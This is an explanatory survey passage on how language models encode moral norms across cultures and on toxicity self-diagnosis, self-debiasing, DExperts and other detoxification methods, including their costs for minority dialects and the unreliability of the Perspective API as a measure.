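The utilitarian task asks which of two experiences is more pleasant. If the model's moral judgements reflected only what is pleasant, it might do better on this task than on judging right and wrong. Its weak result may be evidence against that explanation, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. For example, one utilitarian question compares two games of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, one that made him giggle and one that tired him out for a nap.

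The algorithm also reduced prejudice. The researchers applied rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to 213 social groups. When asked directly, the pretrained models failed to affirm the right in 12% of statements, and the instruction-trained models in 10%. With the algorithm, the failure rate was 4%.

These results strongly suggest that moral judgements do not come only from later training. The main weakness is that both datasets had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the questions and answers in pretraining. Alizadeh and colleagues do not report checking for this. The ETHICS questions are also clearer than many real cases, because the dataset's creators discarded questions on which people disagreed.

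### Whose norms

The people who labelled ETHICS lived in the United States, Canada and Britain, so a high score means agreement with them. Hämmerl and colleagues asked whether a model trained on many languages also learns the norms of many cultures. They machine-translated the BERT study's verbs and questions, and gave a multilingual model and five single-language models the same kind of sentence training. The table shows how strongly the models' moral scores correlated with the answers given by the BERT study's online participants.

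| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

So a moral direction also exists in languages other than English. But the online group answered in English, and the researchers had no answers from Arabic or Czech speakers. The correlation of 0.77 for Arabic might mean that Arabic text contains similar norms, or that the model failed to capture how those norms differ.

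The results hint that English norms spread to other languages inside the multilingual model. Its German and English scores correlated at 0.95, compared with 0.89 for the separate German and English models. For Chinese and English, the figures were 0.94 and 0.91. When the researchers gave the models a Moral Foundations questionnaire, the differences between answers in different languages did not reliably match those between people in different countries.

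Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, kept to English and named the country in the sentence. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to opposite endings, such as "In [country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" and "never justifiable". For each of five pairs of endings, with w⁺ and w⁻ as the last words of the approving and disapproving versions, the score is

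log (P(w⁺) / P(w⁻))

They averaged the five scores and compared the result with two surveys. The World Values Survey covers 19 moral topics in 55 countries, and a Pew Research Center survey covers eight topics in 40.

When no country was named, GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with those of the online group from the BERT study. When countries were named, the correlation was 0.41 for the World Values Survey and 0.50 for the Pew survey. GPT-2's correlations were 0.21 and 0.47. Even these lower figures overstate how well the models capture differences between countries, because they also reflect differences between topics. A model that gave every country the same ratings, with violence rated worse than divorce, would still get a positive correlation.

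The models estimated moral norms more accurately for rich Western countries than for the rest. GPT-3 also made errors that resemble stereotypes. For countries outside the rich West, it rated wife-beating and political violence as more acceptable than people there said they were. For rich Western countries, it rated homosexuality and divorce as less acceptable than people there did. Fine-tuning the models on the surveys improved their estimates across countries but made them worse at predicting the English-speaking group's answers.

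Models newer than GPT-3 were trained on far more text in languages other than English. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) still describes language models' moral judgements as inconsistent across languages, citing among other work a test of moral dilemmas in ten languages.

Hu and colleagues compared how Llama 3.1 represents moral norms in English and Chinese, and found evidence of partial overlap. They trained probes in one language and tested them in the other. Probes for the vices of sanctity, such as defilement, worked well in both directions. Probes for care did 28 percentage points better when trained in Chinese and tested in English than the reverse, while probes for the virtues of sanctity did 30 points better from English to Chinese.

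These gaps could result from how the researchers built their sentences. They used separate English and Chinese dictionaries of moral words, which sort actions differently. The Chinese one lists refusing bribes under loyalty, where an English speaker would expect fairness, and counts a protest as a breach of authority. A probe trained on one set of categories would fail on the other even if the model represented both languages identically. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' cultural one. They suggest, for example, that the model's Chinese idea of care includes the broader Confucian virtue of benevolence.

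### Delphi and its critics

The sharpest dispute over such work concerns Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. They trained a language model on the Norm Bank and put it online, where people could describe a situation and receive a moral judgement.

Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to the task itself. Delphi's developers had described it as a model of descriptive ethics, which reports what people believe, but Talat and colleagues called it an inconsistent model of normative ethics, which tells people what to do. They argued that any system that issues moral judgements creates and reinforces norms. They also pointed out that some of the training data confuse moral questions with medical advice or mere sentiment.

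The developers' defence relies on the same distinction. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the developers released the Norm Bank explicitly as a record of its participants' views, not as a standard for anyone to follow. On this view, Delphi predicts what those participants would say, and its predictions can be accurate even if the participants are wrong.

This defence works for the data, but less well for the system. The developers included material on social prejudice in the Norm Bank to make models trained on it less biased. That was sensible, but it was a choice about which views a model ought to express, and it would be unnecessary if the aim were only to record opinion. An answer such as "it's wrong" also reads as a verdict, since the system doesn't specify whose opinion it is predicting.

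The objection is much weaker against the probe studies, which claim only that certain information is present in a model. Neither kind of work can show that a norm is right, because every accuracy figure measures agreement with some group of people, and groups can agree on something wrong. A truly descriptive system would at least have to name the group. On divorce alone, the World Values Survey gives 55 national averages, and people within each country also disagree.

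## Models that detect and suppress their own toxic words

Schick and colleagues used the same model to generate text and to judge it, whereas the BERT filter used one model to judge another's text. They first tested whether a model can detect toxic text, which they call self-diagnosis. They then used the model's response to a description of toxic text to make the model generate less such text, which they call self-debiasing. Neither step needs labelled examples, further training or a second model.

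### Asking a model what a text contains

For self-diagnosis, the researchers put a text in quotation marks and add a question, such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", followed by the word "Answer:". Of the model's probabilities for the next token, the researchers use only two:

p(threat | text) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, the result is 0.75, however likely other words are.

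They tested six attributes that the Perspective API scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. The questions described each attribute in nearly the same words as Perspective's own descriptions. For each attribute, they took 20,000 texts that GPT-2 had written, half with the highest Perspective scores and half with the lowest. A text counted as a threat, for example, if its threat score was above 0.5.

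The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any of the six attributes. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 72.7% of the time on average, and the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, was right 87.3% of the time. Only the GPT-2 figures measure self-diagnosis, because T5 was judging GPT-2's text. T5 was also trained on different data and a different task, so size may not explain all of its lead over GPT2-XL. The rise within the GPT-2 family is better evidence that larger models recognise toxic text more reliably.

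The test is easier than real use because it leaves out the middle of the scale, where most of the doubtful cases are. It also measures agreement with Perspective, which itself makes errors. For toxicity, GPT2-XL's answers correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.64. Gehman and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.65 between Perspective and human readers, but on a different and much smaller set of texts.

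Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "True" and "False" hardly changed the results, nor did most other single-word substitutions in the question. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" made almost every model perform much worse, even though they add nothing to the meaning. Larger models still did better than smaller ones.

The most informative change was to drop the definition and ask only whether the text contained "toxic language". The smaller models then fell to chance accuracy, but the larger ones still did reasonably well, so they had evidently learned roughly what people mean by "toxic" from pretraining.

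Instruction training greatly improves recognition. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, tested models on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups in which the hateful ones mostly avoid slurs. The pretrained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters missed no toxic sentences but called 53% of the harmless ones toxic. The instruction-trained version also missed none, and called only 1% of the harmless ones toxic. ToxiGen had been public for years, so some of its sentences may have been in the training data.

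Yet when the researchers gave the same instruction-trained model openings from ToxiGen, 39.5% of its responses scored as toxic. The openings are a deliberate stress test, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but it shows that a model that can recognize toxic text can still often produce it. Zhang and colleagues cut the rate to 20.0% by having the model flag and rewrite its own toxic sentences, then training it to prefer the rewritten ones.

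### Penalising the words that a toxic prompt makes likelier

Self-debiasing works while the model is writing. At each step, the researchers run the model on the text so far, and then again with a sentence in front of it, such as "The following text contains a threat:". Words that suit a threat become more likely in the second run. For each word w, they calculate the difference:

Δ(w) = p(w | text) − p(w | toxic prompt + text)

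If Δ is zero or positive, they keep the word's ordinary probability. If it is negative, they multiply that probability by e^(λΔ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. In the experiments, they never let the multiplier fall below 0.01.

The table works this out for a common word and a rare one, before rescaling.

| | Common word | Rare word |
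|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Probability after the toxic prompt | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Δ | −0.20 | −0.009 |
| Multiplier at λ = 10 | 0.135 | 0.914 |
| New probability at λ = 10 | 0.0135 | 0.0009 |
| Multiplier at λ = 100 | 0.01 (the minimum) | 0.407 |

The toxic prompt made the common word three times as likely and the rare word ten times as likely, so the rare word is the clearer sign of a threat. But at λ = 10 the common word loses 86% of its probability and the rare word only 9%, because the penalty depends on the absolute difference between a word's probabilities with and without the toxic prompt. That difference can't be large for a rare word, and many slurs are rare in most contexts.

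### Why the prompt asks for toxic text

The method prompts for a threat in order to avoid one because a direct instruction would need a "not", and Kassner and Schütze had found that negation often had no effect on models of the time.

The instruction "The following text is not racist:" could distort a model's output even if the model handled the "not" correctly. After those words, a reader expects something that touches on race, or that somebody might mistake for racism, and would be surprised by a remark about the sunshine. The instruction would therefore change the probability of nearly every word. Self-debiasing is less invasive because words that get no penalty keep their relative probabilities. For example, if "sunny" was twice as likely as "cloudy" and neither is penalized, that ratio stays the same.

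The method also extends easily to several attributes. The researchers run the model with one prompt per attribute and use the lowest Δ, so a word gets a penalty if any of the prompts makes it more likely. Users can choose which attributes to suppress, so a crime novelist, for instance, could allow violent language and still suppress attacks on identity. Each added attribute slows generation, and with all six the model has to process seven versions of the text for every token.

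Later evidence suggests that this indirect method made sense for GPT-2 but not for its successors. In *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) put a plain instruction to be polite, respectful and kind in front of the prompt. With a later version of GPT-3, this reduced the average rate of the six attributes from 11.9% to 7.2%, while an instruction to be rude and hateful raised it to 32.6%. The instruction to be rude did not make GPT-2's text worse.

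### Results on hard prompts

Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that lead many models to write highly toxic text. GPT2-XL continued each prompt with 20 tokens. It used beam search, which here kept the three likeliest partial texts at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. The table gives the percentage of continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more. These percentages are not comparable with toxicity probability, because each prompt has only one continuation.

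| System | Average of six attributes | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 39.4% | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| Word filter | 27.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Word filter and λ = 10 | 22.2% | 36.5% | – |
| DAPT | 32.8% | 51.5% | 18.8 |
| DAPT and λ = 10 | 25.0% | 40.8% | 18.9 |

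Perplexity, measured here on Wikipedia articles, is the exponential of the average penalty −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right token. A perplexity of 17.5 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 17.5, or 5.7%. Self-debiasing at λ = 100 lowers this probability to 4.7%. At λ = 10, it barely lowers the probability and removes about a quarter of the unwanted text.

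A list of banned words did slightly better than self-debiasing at λ = 10, but it also blocks those words in harmless contexts. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The comparison with DAPT is less fair, because Schick and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 non-toxic documents, while Gehman and colleagues had used about 150,000.

Beam search also hides the weakness with rare words, because it follows only the most likely text, where rare words seldom appear. If the model sampled its tokens at random, as in the standard test, slurs that kept 91% of their small probabilities would occasionally turn up.

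Crowdworkers in the United States, three for each text, rated continuations of 100 of the prompts with and without self-debiasing at λ = 100. The average share of texts they judged to have an unwanted attribute fell from 25.2% to 12.7% with self-debiasing. Perspective's figures for the same prompts were much higher, at 43.8% and 19.7%, but showed a similar relative drop. The workers also found the self-debiased texts slightly more fluent (87.0% against 83.3%), although a difference that small could easily be chance with 100 prompts.

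Self-debiasing sometimes left the output unchanged. One prompt came from a police report that quotes a man swearing at a mother. GPT2-XL continued the quotation with a death threat, written three times. At λ = 10, the self-debiased model wrote the same words, which scored 0.95 for toxicity.

The likely reason is that the text already read like a threat, so a prompt saying it contained one added little. At low values of λ, the method is therefore weakest when the context is most toxic. Suppose the toxic prompt raises the next word's probability only from 0.90 to 0.95. Then Δ is −0.05, the multiplier at λ = 10 is 0.61, and after rescaling the word still has a probability of about 0.85. At λ = 100, the probability would drop to 0.08.

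Like the BERT filter, self-debiasing can also penalise harmless words, because it judges unfinished sentences.

### Real, reversed and meaningless descriptions

These results suggest that GPT-2's knowledge of rude language helps it avoid such language. Schick and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced the full descriptions with keywords such as "rude" and "violent". The method worked less well (22.3% at λ = 100), so the longer descriptions apparently helped.

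Morabito and colleagues tested more severely whether the model understands the description. If it does, a prompt that announces polite language should make polite words more likely. The method would penalise those words, so the output should become ruder. They ran self-debiasing with GPT-2 Large on 1,200 hard prompts at λ = 100 and changed only the description.

| Description in the prompt | Average of six attributes |
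|---|---|
| No self-debiasing | 22.2% |
| Real ("rude, disrespectful …") | 9.7% |
| Reversed ("polite, respectful …") | 13.0% |
| Random letters | 15.8% |
| Blank | 19.0% |

The reversed description produced about three-quarters of the normal reduction, and random letters produced about half. Much of the effect therefore does not depend on the model's knowledge of toxic language.

This may be because any sentence placed in front of a text slightly shifts the probabilities of the next words, and at λ = 100 the formula heavily penalizes even small increases. A word whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.13 loses 95% of its probability, even if the rise has nothing to do with toxicity. These prompts are in the test because their most likely continuations are toxic, so almost any disturbance will tend to make the output less toxic. This, perhaps together with GPT-2's poor grasp of opposites,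 would also explain why the reversed description helped.

The real description accounts for the drop from 15.8% to 9.7%, about half of the total reduction. That part does seem to come from the meaning of the words. It's good evidence that GPT-2 associates the description with certain kinds of language, but weaker evidence that it can tell rude from polite.

Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023) repeated both steps with GPT2-XL in *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*. Self-diagnosis was right 65% of the time on the original six attributes, down from 72.7%. They attribute the drop to texts by GPT-3 that had since entered the dataset. Self-debiasing reduced the average scores for the six attributes by 50%. Schick and colleagues had reported a similar reduction of 47% at λ = 50, but they measured the share of texts scoring above 0.5.

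Kumar and colleagues also applied self-debiasing to insults and political bias. GPT2-XL recognised insults better than any other attribute (72%), yet self-debiasing lowered the insult score by only 27% and the political bias score by 21%. Penalising single words works well against swearing because the words themselves are offensive, but an insult can be made of ordinary words, and a politically biased sentence stays biased if the model only avoids a politician's name.

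### Stereotypes, and newer models

Perspective doesn't score stereotypes, so Schick and colleagues also used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives a higher likelihood to the more stereotyped sentence, and 50% is ideal. For this test, the toxic prompt introduced a text that "discriminates against people because of their" gender, religion and so on. With λ = 50, they tested two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model also trained on web pages. The table shows the overall scores, race, and every category in which some model got worse.

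| Pairs | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.5 → 56.8 | 59.7 → 56.4 | 65.5 → 58.8 |
| Race | 58.1 → 54.5 | 60.1 → 54.1 | 64.2 → 52.3 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9 → 77.4 | 65.5 → 69.1 | 64.3 → 67.9 |
| Disability | 61.7 → 66.7 | 76.7 → 75.0 | 70.0 → 63.3 |
| Age | 55.2 → 48.3 | 55.2 → 57.5 | 71.3 → 64.4 |
| Occupation | 59.9 → 60.5 | 56.4 → 51.2 | 66.9 → 64.5 |

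Some categories have only a few dozen sentence pairs, so single results may be noise, but the score for sexual orientation got worse in all three models. Schick and colleagues attribute this to pairs such as one that contrasts "You can't trust gay guys at all" with the same sentence about straight guys. Both sentences discriminate because of sexual orientation, so the prompt makes both more likely and the method penalises both. They also suspect that RoBERTa improved most because it was trained on more biased text and could therefore detect it better.

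*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five methods on BERT, GPT-2 and two similar models, and rated self-debiasing the strongest, more for its consistency than for the size of its effect. On StereoSet, another test of stereotypes, self-debiasing lowered GPT-2's gender score from 62.7% to 60.8%. Another method lowered it to 56.1% but more than doubled the model's perplexity, while self-debiasing raised perplexity by only 6%.

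They also warned that damaging a model can improve its score on these tests, because a model that picks sentences at random gets a perfect 50%. StereoSet therefore has a second score, the share of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". A random model would also get 50% on this score, but higher is better.

That warning mattered for later models. In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied self-debiasing to GPT-2 and three models from 2024. The table gives their results for gender, in percent.

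| Model | Prefers the stereotype | Prefers sense to nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 60.3 | 93.4 → 89.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 65.7 | 94.6 → 58.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 61.8 | 93.6 → 54.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 65.5 | 95.8 → 55.8 |

After self-debiasing, the newer models could barely distinguish meaningful sentences from nonsense, so their lower stereotype scores mean little. Results were similar for religion, and for race in Gemma and Mistral. The method clearly succeeded only for race in Llama 3, where the stereotype score fell from 65.0% to 60.9% and the model lost only 2.5 points on the nonsense test. Newer models may react more strongly to a sentence placed before the text, which would produce larger differences and harsher penalties at the same λ. A gentler setting might have done less harm.

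Nobody appears to have published a test of how the original method affects toxicity in models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers now mostly use its name for a different method, in which a model answers, reviews its answer for bias and then answers again. Results vary widely. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026) used Gemma 4 26B to grade other models' answers and found that reviewing its own verdicts raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 92% on a test of whether it favours long answers. *Self-Debias* (2026), which trains models to correct themselves, reports that Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.5 points on average when it was only prompted to do so. Some of the gains may not reflect a real reduction in bias, since *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often lowered their bias scores by giving evasive answers.

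### What labelled examples add

Self-debiasing relies on a prompt to bring out a model's toxic side. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained a separate model for that purpose. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic (the "anti-expert") and another on 1.4 million comments that nobody had labelled toxic (the "expert"). A third GPT-2, left as it was, writes the text. Its probability P for each token changes as follows, before rescaling:

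new P = P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

P⁺ is the expert's probability for the token, P⁻ is the anti-expert's, and α, usually 2, sets the strength. Because the formula uses a ratio, it also works for rare words. Suppose the expert gives the two words from the earlier example their ordinary probabilities, 0.10 and 0.001, and the anti-expert gives them 0.30 and 0.01. With α at 2, the formula divides the common word's probability by 9 and the rare word's by 100.

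Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each. They used a larger GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the output itself, so their perplexity figures are not comparable with those of Schick and colleagues.

| System | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Expert writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 |
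| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| DExperts without the expert | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |

The expert was not much use on its own, and most of the benefit came from steering away from toxic text. But the expert does help to isolate toxicity, because both fine-tuned models learned the style of online comments and that style largely cancels out in the ratio. Without the expert, the method also steers away from that style, which probably explains the worse perplexity.

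The version without the expert is the method most similar to self-debiasing, since both compare an ordinary model with a toxic one. Nobody has tested the two on the same prompts with the same measure, so the exact advantage of labelled comments over a one-line description is unknown. The comments clearly make the method more dependable, however, because a model trained on them does not have to understand a description containing words like "disrespectful".

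DExperts also needs surprisingly few toxic comments. With about 650 of them and three minutes of fine-tuning, it reduced expected maximum toxicity to roughly 0.36. A model could hardly learn what abuse looks like from so few examples, so GPT-2 must have learned most of that in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the comments mainly changed which kind of text it produced.

The method also works on models whose parameters are secret, as long as their probabilities are available. Liu and colleagues cut the toxicity probability of a small GPT-3 from 0.515 to 0.111 using only the 100 most likely tokens that OpenAI's interface returned at each step.

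*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the experiment with the smallest GPT-2 and one continuation per prompt. DExperts reduced the share of continuations that scored as toxic from 4.2% to zero on non-toxic prompts. On prompts from ToxiGen, 1.5% of continuations still scored as toxic with DExperts, and the real share of hateful text was probably higher, because classifiers often miss hatred that avoids slurs. Running three models also increased the time per continuation from 0.2 seconds to 2.

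## What lower toxicity scores cost, and how far the scores can be trusted

Most of the improvements described so far are reductions in a Perspective API score. In 2021, two research groups looked at what else changed in GPT-2-era models when the scores fell. Both found that the models became worse at handling harmless text by or about minorities.

### Fewer toxic texts, more false alarms

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three ways to make it less toxic. The first was PPLM. The second was to remove pages with high Perspective scores before training, and the strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. The third was an output filter. The model writes up to four continuations and stops at the first one that a BERT classifier scores below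 0.01 for toxicity. If none passes, it keeps the lowest-scoring one. The table gives toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts.

| System | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The researchers then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from every system. Because a random sample would have contained very few high-scoring texts, they included extra ones and corrected the averages for this. The human toxicity ratings dropped roughly in line with the Perspective scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But the high scores that remained were much less reliable. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored as likely toxic to be harmless.

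The share of texts that are toxic may explain part of this. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in that collection. If only 20% of a model's texts are toxic, the same score means a 69% chance, and if only 2% are, it means 16%. So as a detoxification method makes toxic texts rarer, a larger share of the texts still flagged as toxic are false positives, even if the classifier stays the same.

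The false alarms were also linked to the word "gay", which appeared in 30.2% of the texts from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5. Other errors came from the test, which cuts texts off after 20 tokens and can leave a fragment of a word, such as "ass". Perspective's scores tended to match human ratings better on longer texts.

### What the models lost

Welbl and colleagues measured lost ability by the average penalty per token on ordinary text, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token. The strictest training filter raised this penalty about as much as shrinking the model to a third of its size. Even on pages that scored below 0.1 for toxicity, the penalty rose by 7%. Readers found the model's own writing about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

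Filtering hurt the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors about equally well (penalties of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering worsened its predictions more for the women. Among the texts about ethnic groups, the unfiltered model predicted those about Hispanic Americans best, and these predictions worsened the most. Filtering also widened an existing gap between African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and what the researchers call White-aligned English. The unfiltered model's penalty was 5.53 on tweets in AAE and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English, probably because only 0.07% of C4's documents are in AAE.

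*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compared the dialects more directly, using tweets in AAE and equivalents in White-aligned English. It applied four methods to a medium-sized GPT-2: DAPT, PPLM, an output filter that keeps the least toxic of ten continuations, and GeDi. Like DExperts, GeDi adjusts a model's probabilities using those of another fine-tuned model.

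PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, that ratio rose to almost 400 in the extreme case. For their main comparison, they ran GeDi at a hundredth of its default strength because the default made perplexity nearly infinite.

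High perplexity doesn't prove that a model writes badly, so Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare each method's continuations with the original GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but all except DAPT also reduced fluency. Quality fell further on AAE prompts, especially in how well the text stayed on topic. For example, GeDi continued one AAE prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The sample is small, and crowdworkers who don't know AAE may have misjudged its fluency and style, but the perplexity results show the same pattern.

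Perplexity is a poor test of output filters, however. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts any text at least a share ε of the time, the average penalty per token can rise by at most

−(1/n) × ln ε

where n is the length of the text in tokens. Suppose a filter rejects a harmless 100-token biography 99 times out of 100. The biography becomes up to 100 times rarer in the model's output, yet the penalty rises by no more than 0.046 per token. A filter could thus almost silence a topic without much effect on perplexity.

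### How the bias gets in

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labelled comments behind all four methods. It happens in roughly this order:

1. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those groups are unusually common in toxic text. Crowdworkers who don't know AAE also label harmless sentences in it as toxic.
2. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat identity words and features of the dialect as signs of toxicity.
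3. The detoxification method applies what the classifier has learned. DAPT trains the model on text with fewer of these words, while PPLM, GeDi and output filters steer it away from them as it writes.
4. The model then avoids harmless subjects, or changes the topic when someone writes to it in AAE.

For example, suppose that 20% of the comments containing the word "Muslim" are toxic, compared with 5% of the others. The odds of toxicity are then almost five times as high for comments containing the word. In a finished sentence about Muslim neighbours bringing soup, the other words can offset this association. A method that scores unfinished sentences may suppress "Muslim" before those words appear.

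DExperts also learns from labelled comments, so it should have the same weakness. Applying any of these methods more strongly makes the problem worse.

Self-debiasing uses no labelled comments, so it avoids the crowdworkers' mistakes, but it doesn't avoid the association between minorities and abuse, which is also present in the web text the model learned from. If a group's name appears mostly next to insults in that text, a prompt announcing hateful text will make the name more likely, and self-debiasing will then penalise it. Xu and colleagues expected prompt-based methods to share this bias, but neither audit tested self-debiasing. The nearest evidence is Schick and colleagues' own test of stereotypes, where scores for sexual orientation got worse in all three models. The moral filter built on BERT may have the same problem, since its judgements also come from existing text.

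A model's knowledge of toxicity also depends on what its developers leave in the training data. Welbl and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers on their models' internal numbers and measured the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The strictest filtering of the training data lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.73. They suspect such filtering would also weaken self-debiasing.

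### How well Perspective measures toxicity

People agree only moderately about what is toxic. Welbl and colleagues' raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But human disagreement doesn't explain all of Perspective's errors. According to Perspective, the unfiltered model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 after prompts in AAE and 0.59 after prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. These averages describe typical continuations, while Perspective's figures depend on the most toxic of 25. The human ratings also cover only 100 texts per dialect, so a small real difference is possible. Still, most of the gap in Perspective's figures probably comes from the classifier.

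Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotators of its training data could label a comment as toxic for either reason alone. The tool also does badly outside its intended use. Its best possible F1 score was 0.33 when measured against human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress.

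Jigsaw also retrained the classifier several times without announcing it. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was identical. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the top quarter of the scale, only about 5,200 would still score that high.

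Such changes distort comparisons between papers, because a method scored later may look better only because the classifier now gives the same text lower scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published output of UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 0.332 to 0.236. The original UDDIA paper had taken its figures for competing methods from the earlier DExperts paper. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods than before, and DAPT looked better.

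Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the model outputs in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that then covered 37 models. Although the benchmark was only about six months old, the share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. Comparisons are safer within a paper that scored all its texts at the same time, but even these depend on the version of the scoring tool.

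### Hatred without rude words

The false alarms make detoxified models look more toxic than they are, and missed hatred has the opposite effect. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. Here are Perspective's error rates on three collections.

| Texts | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (mostly open abuse) | 20.9% | 3.3% |
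| Social Bias Inference Corpus (stereotypes in real posts) | 55% | 21.8% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly without slurs) | 75.4% | 1.2% |

One ToxiGen sentence claims, in the style of a scientific finding and without any slur or swearword, that a person's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. The results on ToxiGen suggest that Perspective misses hateful sentences partly because of the cut-off. Perspective scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so many hateful sentences score above the harmless ones but still below the cut-off. A lower cut-off would catch more of them, but it would also flag more harmless text elsewhere.

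If a detoxification method replaces slurs with politely worded prejudice, its Perspective toxicity score will fall even though the text is still hateful. This problem affects every detoxification result that relies on Perspective.

Errors also vary by language. According to Hartmann and colleagues' review, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that German text, by contrast, scores consistently higher than text in any other language tested, even when the texts are random Wikipedia summaries. When *Aya Model* (2024) translated one set of English prompts into other languages, some languages also scored consistently higher than others, though the translations may have added some toxicity.

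*HateDay* (2024) uses a more realistic sample of 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four countries where English dominates on Twitter. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective detects hate speech very poorly in real-world settings but still outperforms academic classifiers.

### What replaces Perspective

Perspective will shut down within weeks. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access after February 2026 and is not directly helping users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to check old results, but not to score a new model's output.

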